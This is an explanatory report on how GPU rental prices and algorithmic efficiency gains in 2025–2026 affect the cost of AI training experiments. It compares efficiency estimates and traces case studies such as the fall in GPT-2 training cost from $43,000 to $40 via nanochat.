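Older chips look like better value in posted prices. Sarı found that the median posted price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100 and A100, rose only from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Some of that increase probably comes from B200s joining the group, since few were available to rent in 2024.

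### Why prices rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes most of the rise to demand, especially from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and generate far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Image and video generators also added to demand. As one sign of the growth, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. SemiAnalysis argues that customers who get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools will tolerate much higher rents. A university group earns no revenue from its experiments, so it has to compete for the same chips on a fixed budget.

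The price of memory chips rose sharply at the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of ordinary computer memory in the first quarter of 2026 were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Expensive memory affects rents by holding back new supply, though it doesn't raise the cost of running an H100 that is already in a data centre. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new data-centre equipment. Customers who would have rented those machines competed for the existing ones instead.

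Slow delivery made the shortage worse. In March, a customer ordering new Blackwell capacity had to wait until June or July, and other customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. AI labs also kept renewing their H100 and H200 contracts, so older chips didn't return to the market as people had expected.

SemiAnalysis knows this market well because it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, but it also helps arrange rentals and sells its research to investors. Its account fits the timing of the rise but doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Tunguz points out that the B200's price tended to jump around the release of major new models. This is weaker evidence, because developers release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release.

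### What the forward curve predicted

A forward curve shows the future prices that today's contracts imply. Suppose a 12-month contract for a chip costs $4.40 an hour and a 24-month contract costs $4.00. Ignoring interest, the second year must cost 2 × $4.00 − $4.40 = $3.60 an hour, so the contracts imply that rents will fall. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) describes such a curve, which Silicon Data opened to customers in April 2026. The company presents the implied prices as the industry's collective expectation of future rents.

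Silicon Data's curve for November 2025 implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 a year later, 15 percent below the price at the time. The actual price was $7.21, 84 percent above the forecast. A project that used the curve to budget $50,000 would have needed $92,000. Extrapolating from chip price-performance would have produced a less accurate forecast of about $3.10.

Prediction market traders also misjudged rental prices. 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reports that Ornn's index of B200 rental prices fell after reaching $6.11 on 30 May 2026, and that traders on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events, doubted it would reach that level again. By 8 November, the index was close to $10.

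An implied price may be lower than the price people expect, because owners may accept less in return for a guaranteed income. But that discount is unlikely to explain an error of 84 percent. Both forecasts failed in the same boom, so they don't show that market forecasts are always too low. Anyone who predicted falling rents in late 2023 was right for two years. But the two failures do show that a one-year forecast can be wrong by nearly a factor of two even when it comes from people with money at stake. Confident claims that an experiment will be affordable by a particular year deserve at least that much doubt.

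The market seems to expect prices to ease again. In the six months to November 2026, the B200's short-term rental price rose 28 percent, but the price rose 22 percent on 12-month contracts and only 14 percent on 24-month contracts, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

Futures contracts would let renters protect themselves against such errors. CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced in August that it planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes on 5 October, pending regulatory review. Each contract would represent a month's rent for one chip, or about $2,200 for an H100 at the November price. A group planning to rent next year could buy contracts now, and if the index rose, the profit on them would offset the higher rent. The profit might not cover the full increase, because the group's own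 provider could raise prices by more than the index rose.

### Signs of a reversal

In late November 2026, several signs pointed to falling rents. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, had cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips by up to about 35 percent. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that the hourly price fell from $15 to $15.50 before the cut to between $10 and $12 after it. Small customers now paid about the same as large ones, so they had mostly stopped paying a premium for scarce chips.

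Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below Ornn's price at the time. Ornn's indexes were already falling. The B200 was 9 percent below its early November peak, the H200 was down 16 percent, and the B300 had lost 24 percent since mid-October.

Other owners had spare capacity too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspected that some startups had committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that new export rules curbing Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free up capacity for American labs in the short term.

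SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputes that rents are falling overall. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he says that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has an interest in high rents, but even by his account prices are falling for nearly every academic experiment, since few would need more than 5,000 chips.

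A few weeks of lower prices do not establish a trend. Ornn's B200 index also fell in June before climbing to a new high. H100 rents would have to drop 36 percent to return to their November 2025 level.

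## How much less compute the same result needs

Chip rents rose 57 percent in the year to November 2026, so a training experiment got cheaper over that year only if researchers found a way to run it with less compute. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given result, but estimates of the reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. The low figure comes from controlled runs on small models, while the high one comes from tracking how quickly developers match scores that a larger model has already reached. The compute needed for a small experiment that can't borrow from larger models should fall at a rate much closer to the low figure.

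### How researchers measure the saving

Researchers express an improvement in algorithmic efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of the old method's compute, C:

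gain(C) = C ÷ compute the new method needs to match the old one

A researcher can measure the gain in a cheap run and apply it to an expensive one if the gain is the same at every compute budget. If it grows with compute, measurements on large models will overstate the savings in small experiments.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how much less compute the same result needs. One is to collect the release dates, scores and training compute of existing models and calculate how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. This covers the whole field, but the models differ in many ways at once, and developers often keep their training compute secret. The other is an ablation, in which researchers train a model with and without one improvement and compare the compute each version needs for the same score. This isolates the improvement's effect, but it takes many training runs,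 so the models are usually small.

### The headline rates

In the best-known early estimate, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019 (recounted in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024). The requirement halved about every 15 months.

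Estimates of how quickly the required compute falls depend heavily on the score to be matched. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for a model that labels 60 percent of images correctly halves every 7.7 months. For a model that labels 88 percent correctly, they estimate a halving time of less than one month.

Ho and colleagues did the equivalent for language models. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, on standard collections of text. They started from the formula behind the Chinchilla ratio:

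loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. To account for progress over time, they assumed that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it has, by a percentage that compounds each year. The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, much faster than progress in chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, 2- to 6-fold a year.

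Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but Ho and colleagues warn against taking that number literally. Their data show no saving as large as 10,000-fold, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

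### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that every lab had equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that some labs have better methods than others, and that a lab probably chooses how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its methods are.

If a lab with excellent methods can release the best model using a modest dataset, while its rival needs a huge one just to stay close, the huge dataset will appear in the records to have had little effect. A statistical fit to those records will then underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the fall in loss to the passage of time, which the formula counts as algorithmic progress.

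In the mathematics, the yearly rate of progress in using data is one fitted number divided by another:

rate = yearly fall in loss from better methods ÷ β

β measures how much adding data helps, so a β that is too low makes the estimated rate at which compute needs fall too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. On that comparison, Ho and colleagues overstate the rate ninefold. If the same correction applied to their whole estimate, compute needs would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

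Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way if the labs with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year produced estimates of 16.5 or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the bias. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter. The obvious remedy is to run experiments in which the researchers choose both the method and the compute.

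### What controlled runs found

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to see where the 22,000-fold saving came from. They trained Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They also trained LSTMs, the older architecture that Transformers replaced after 2017, with up to 20.5 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, or fewer than 600 GPU-hours.

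The ablations changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of these changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap, and multiplying gains from different papers will probably overestimate the total.

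They then added other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

The missing part may come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained each architecture at a range of sizes and plotted loss against compute. A modern Transformer and a "retro" one without most of the later refinements improved at almost the same rate, so those refinements gave roughly the same gain at every size tested. The LSTM improved more slowly. Its reducible loss, the part above the minimum any model can reach, scaled as compute to the power −0.067, compared with −0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach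 an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. With those exponents, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

The other improvement of this kind is the move to the Chinchilla ratio. As their budgets grew, developers following the earlier rule added too many parameters and too little data. This mistake wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas rather than by training models.

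They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla ratio by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the natural way to compare their shares. On that basis, the first two, which grow with scale, account for 88 percent of the total.

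### Why small budgets gained much less

If most of the saving appears only in large runs, researchers with small budgets have missed most of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress may have made training only 20 times more efficient over about a decade. That is a gain of about 35 percent a year, slightly slower than the recent growth in chips' 16-bit speed per dollar.

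Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) makes the same comparison at a more realistic size, using figures from the first version of the study. The gain was 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs grew with the frontier, but 155-fold for those whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from adopting the Transformer, which can't help developers who already use it.

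Any forecast of efficiency gains depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero. A group that trains ordinary Transformers today could halve its compute by switching to mixture-of-experts models, but only once. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts models, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the advantage kept growing with compute, so large compute budgets again benefit more than small ones.

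The main objection to this work is how far it extrapolates. Anson Ho notes that it draws conclusions about models at 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The first version extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. The current version stops at 1.3 × 10²², still more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest run. Small errors in the exponents become large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

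This objection is serious for explanations of progress at the frontier. It weakens the conclusion about small experiments much less, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains at that scale directly. The 1-billion-parameter example run, at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is about a hundred times larger than their biggest runs, so its gains are less certain.

Past gains may also have favoured large runs because developers were looking for improvements at that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Progress on small budgets could then be faster than it has been so far, but there is little direct evidence of this.

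### How much comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments don't measure the gains from better data. Patel and Han tested data and methods separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest text collection contains only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web, with a trained classifier selecting the text most likely to improve a model.

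They trained models on combinations of data and model recipes, using budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The largest of these runs would cost about $20 at $3 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation. At that size, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same result 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

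Changing both gave a 1.57-fold improvement a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is only a third of the two gains multiplied together. By coincidence, 1.57-fold a year is exactly enough to cancel the rise in chip rents in the year to November 2026.

This is probably the most useful estimate for someone planning a small experiment, because the runs are recent and controlled and start from a Transformer. But Patel and Han chose one recipe and one text collection to represent each year, and other choices could give a different rate. Tests of coding or mathematics would probably reward different data. They also left out synthetic data, text that AI models write for training other models.

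Byrnes (2026) guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have cut the compute needed by less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This is close to Patel and Han's figure of 24 percent a year for model recipes alone. But it only weakly confirms that figure, because Byrnes isn't an expert in training language models and relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues.

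Millidge had argued a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. According to Anson Ho's summary of the evidence, developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. But Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including new attention mechanisms and the Muon optimiser.

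The benefit of careful filtering seems to shrink as models grow, unlike the advantage of Transformers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that large models with enough training do better when it is kept. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has so little capacity that each bad document takes up room a better one could have used. Filtering is therefore one of the few ways to save compute that help small experiments more than large ones, provided researchers are free to choose the text.

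### Catching up with results already achieved

The estimates that show the fastest progress measure catch-up, which means reaching a score with less compute after another model has already reached it. Advancing the frontier means getting a better top model from a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster than this because developers know the score is possible, have often read how someone else reached it, and can use the stronger model to help train their own. Most small experiments depend on catch-up, since they need a model with some known ability rather than the best model.

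Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each score on an index of ten benchmarks, fitted a line through those that set new records for low training compute. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and about 60-fold by a weighted average. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

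Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the score chosen. With only the most reliable compute figures, the rate was 1.2-fold a year at one score and 19,400-fold at another. One commenter took this to mean the method doesn't work. Scher replied that even the lower results were mostly above the 3-fold rate he had previously believed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method as a check and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, but it had too few models to test whether progress depends on scale.

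High catch-up rates also reflect changes that don't make an equivalent model cheaper to train. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises their scores but uses more compute each time they run. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Scher's compute figures mostly leave out the later stages of training, although he thinks these stages used little compute for most of the models.

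In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) help separate efficiency gains that all developers share from those that only some achieve. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, from about 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. On H100s at $3 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the earlier amount would cost about $265,000 and the later one $5,300. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

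Progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for the same result by only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Much of the rest of the reduction comes from differences between developers and between individual models. Even among one major developer's models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. An outside group can expect to benefit from the shared progress, but it can't count on reproducing the most efficient model, especially if the developer hasn't published its data and methods.

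### What distillation saves

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It probably explains a good part of fast catch-up. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, using about 3 percent of BERT's training compute.

The saving looks so large partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. A research group that can download a suitable teacher for free does get the full saving. But someone had to train that teacher first, so distillation can't reduce the cost of reaching an ability that no existing model has. Distillation also may not explain all the gains, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

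Distillation also complicates estimates based on the price of running models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open models, which sell for close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for this fall, as small models learn from better and better teacher models.

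The agreement with the older 3-fold estimate for training is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A model can also become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. Developers often train small models on far more text than they would under the Chinchilla ratio, accepting a higher training cost to make every later answer cheaper.

### Current estimates compared

In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for the same result falls about 10-fold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He holds this estimate loosely. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no newer yearly estimate in late November.

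Ho also gives a reason to doubt the 10-fold yearly rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. That seems far too much for two models with fairly similar architectures. Better data and gains that grow with scale might explain the difference, but Ho isn't sure they are enough. A simpler comparison in the same article implies a lower rate, 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a standard knowledge test.

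| Estimate | What it measures | Reduction per year | Years to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Controlled runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | about 3-fold | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
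| Anson Ho | Personal estimate for all stages of training | 10-fold | 1 |
| Scher | Personal estimate for catch-up | 20-fold | 0.8 |

These rates partly measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. The lowest is the only one from controlled training runs, and those runs used small models trained only on human-written web text. The highest includes distillation, later stages of training and the work of the most efficient developers. A group that can use all of those may reduce the compute it needs by much more than 1.57-fold a year.

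### Which savings an experiment can use

Someone who only needs a model that reaches a certain score can use every way to save compute, including distillation. Most training experiments can't use some of them. The next table uses Patel and Han's results to show what a researcher loses by having to keep the 2019 data or model recipe.

| What has to stay as it was | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
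|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |
| The data | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| The model recipe | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both | none | none |

The last row applies to anyone repeating a published procedure step for step. Better software can still shorten the run by raising hardware utilisation, as it did in the cheaper retraining of Pythia-1B, but the number of FLOP stays the same.

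An experiment that compares two models can use this year's architecture and data, as long as both models get the same improvements. Tice and colleagues, for example, needed to control only the AI-related text and were free to improve everything else.

Other experiments restrict which text can be used. The model talkie could use a modern architecture but couldn't be trained on modern web pages, because it had to contain no knowledge from after 1930. Text written by a current chatbot would carry the same risk of introducing later knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats, but distillation could reintroduce that knowledge if the teacher model had been trained on similar text. Even ordinary filtering can spoil a study. A researcher measuring how often a sentence must appear in the training data before a model memorises it can't use a collection with the duplicates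 already removed.

A research question can also be about a particular architecture. Researchers studying how attention develops in an ordinary Transformer can't switch to a mixture-of-experts model to save compute unless they have reason to think the result would be the same.

A budget should also count each saving only once. Byrnes suspects that some high estimates of algorithmic progress include gains that should be counted as hardware progress. If a new chip can handle lower-precision numbers and engineers adapt the training code to use them, the saving already appears in the chip's speed per dollar. If engineers raise utilisation, the saving appears as fewer GPU-hours. The compute-equivalent gain should include only reductions in the FLOP needed for the result.

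The three-year projection for the $250 example run assumed that better methods halve the compute needed every year, leaving an eighth by the end. At Patel and Han's combined rate, the run would need about a quarter of its original compute. If it had to keep its original data, it would need about half.

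## Experiments that became cheap, and some that did not

When compute gets cheaper and an experiment also needs less of it, the two savings multiply. The best-documented case is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $43,000 to train. In January 2026, a model with a slightly higher test score cost $73 to train. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Some other experiments got cheaper even faster, but in nearly all of them researchers matched an old result with new methods, and several relied on a model that someone else had paid to train.

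### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $40

Both prices come from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who maintains nanochat, a small open-source program for training chatbots. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) calculates the 2019 price by multiplying 32 of Google's TPU v3 units by 168 hours and $8 an hour. These figures come from a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card on Hugging Face, and OpenAI may have paid less than the list price. The new model trained for 3.04 hours on eight H100s at about $3 per GPU-hour. Both prices cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

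The price fell in stages:

| Date | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 | about $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 | $40 |

The 2024 price comes from the title of an earlier write-up by Karpathy, listed in Gwern's *‘experience curve’ directory*, a reading list on how technologies get cheaper. The October 2025 entry comes from Willison's *nanochat* (2025), which reported that 12 hours at $24 an hour produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. The last row was still the newest record on 21 June 2026, according to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* prices that run at $48, which is the price of the two-hour run. At $24 an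 hour, 1.65 hours cost $40, nearly 1,100 times less than in 2019.

Every run since 2024 used the same model of chip, so none of the drop from 24 hours to 1.65 came from better hardware. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the sources of the most recent gains. Switching to ClimbMix, a text collection from Nvidia, cut the time by 27 percent. Karpathy had already tried several other collections, and none had helped. AI agents working on their own then found changes that together saved another 11 percent. Using 8-bit arithmetic and processing more text at each step saved 4 to 5 percent each.

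### Less compute or cheaper compute

Splitting the 600-fold fall requires an estimate of GPT-2's training compute, which OpenAI never published. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, quotes the calculation from Epoch AI's database of models. GPT-2's training text was about 40 gigabytes, or 8 billion words, which comes to roughly 10.7 billion tokens. The model read this text several times, so the usual rule becomes:

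compute ≈ 6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 10.7 billion tokens × number of passes

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the number of passes. Epoch AI considers 12 the most likely value but calculates with 20, the average of its estimates. Gundlach uses 10. The nanochat run of January 2026 took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which gives three possible splits:

| Passes over the text | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | Reduction in compute | Reduction in price per FLOP |
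|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 22-fold | 27-fold |
| 12 | 1.15 × 10²¹ | 27-fold | 22-fold |
| 20 | 1.92 × 10²¹ | 44-fold | 13-fold |

So the two savings were similar in size. The compute needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured in controlled runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes two other analyses of progress since GPT-2. In these, Whitfill and Gundlach each estimate that FLOP efficiency rose 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Their totals, 707-fold and 75-fold, differ much more, partly because they count different things.

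The price per FLOP also fell for two reasons. The first is that peak speed became 6.3 times cheaper to rent, since a TPU v3 unit offered about 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, while an H100 offers 989 trillion at 16 bits for $3. The second is higher utilisation. OpenAI's 32 units could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in a week, so the GPT-2 run used 24 percent of their peak if it made 20 passes over the text, and 12 percent if it made 10. The nanochat run used 50 percent, which leaves room for less than another doubling.

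Byrnes gives a similar split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The last two together reduce compute 40-fold. These figures are weak support, because Byrnes chose them to multiply to 600.

Gundlach did the same for the $672 run of 2024. He attributed a 10-fold gain to the chips, 3-fold to better data and fewer passes over it, and the remaining 2.25-fold to utilisation and other software gains. But he used the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual, the chips contributed only about 5.5-fold and the remainder doubles to about 4.5-fold.

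Repeating OpenAI's procedure at nanochat's utilisation would cost $1,600 to $3,200 today, depending on the number of passes over the training text. At 20 passes, the cost has fallen by a factor of only 1.45 a year. An exact repeat is impossible because OpenAI never released the text.

### What "the same result" means

Karpathy considers GPT-2 beaten when a new model scores higher on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The $73 model scored 0.2585, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2.

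That difference is smaller than the variation between identical runs. Karpathy trained the model of 4 March seven times, and its scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three runs fell short of GPT-2. The average was only 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, with a standard error of about 0.002, so the record is effectively a tie. The next record beat GPT-2 by a much clearer margin, averaging 0.2690 over five runs. The table of prices also combines results from different tests. Karpathy judged the 2024 model by a single test, HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a short passage.

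The choice of benchmark probably makes the saving look bigger. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the January model learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, which are good preparation for tests of knowledge. Byrnes would be "shocked" if that hadn't played a major role, and Gundlach warns that FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's text did. The cheap model might not match GPT-2 on a measure such as how well it predicts ordinary web text.

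The nanochat model also differs from GPT-2 in its training text, optimiser and many details of its architecture, so researchers can't use it to study what GPT-2 memorised.

For other questions, a model of GPT-2's ability is useless, however little it costs to train. nanochat's documentation compares talking to its model to talking to a kindergartener.

### Seven cases compared

The next table puts GPT-2 beside six other experiments. Where no reliable price exists, it gives GPU-days, meaning one chip used for one day.

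| Experiment | Earlier cost | Later cost | Years between | Fall per year | Main cause | Other models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $43,000 | $73 | 7 | 2.5-fold | Better data and methods, cheaper compute | To filter text |
| BERT | $1,700 | $20 | 5 | 2.4-fold | Faster chips and software | None |
| CIFAR-10 images | $0.26 | $0.001 | 8 | 2-fold | Heavy tuning, faster chips | None |
| ImageNet images | $1,113 | $7.43 | 3 | 5.3-fold | 16-bit chips, better training schedules | None |
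| Go by self-play | 28,000 GPU-days | 570 GPU-days | 1 | 50-fold | Better training methods | None |
| Architecture search | 1,350–1,800 GPU-days | under 1 GPU-day | less than 1 | over 1,000-fold in total | Candidates share parameters | None |
| Image diffusion | $223,000 | $1,890 | 2 | 11-fold | Skipping most of each image | For images and components |

In all seven, the later group matched or approached a result and was free to change the procedure.

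BERT is a Google model from 2018 that turns text into a form useful for tasks such as classification. Google trained the smaller of its two main versions on four Cloud TPUs for four days, or about $1,700 at $4.50 per TPU per hour. In *MosaicBERT*, Portes and colleagues (2023) reached the same average score on a standard set of language tests after 1.13 hours on eight A100s, for about $20. They used a faster implementation of attention, made several changes to the architecture, and stopped processing the blank padding that fills out short texts.

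DAWNBench was a Stanford competition that ranked entries by the time and money they needed to reach a fixed accuracy. One of its datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2018 the teaching group fast.ai trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for $0.26. The current record training time is 1.98 seconds on a single A100 GPU, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. At $1.60 an hour, that run costs about a tenth of a cent.

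Stanford's *AI Index Report 2021* puts the cost of the ImageNet result at $1,113 in 2017 and $7.43 in 2020. But fast.ai had done it for $25 by April 2018, about six months after the $1,113 entry. Most of the fall came in those six months, which suggests that the first entry was a rough baseline and that nobody had yet tried hard to lower the cost.

The Go case best isolates the effect of better methods, because both projects used the same type of chip. Facebook's ELF OpenGo was an open remake of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. ELF OpenGo trained for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. David Wu's KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu varied how deeply the program searched from move to move and trained the network to predict which player would own each point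 on the board at the end of the game. Some of the improvements apply only to Go, so another game would gain less.

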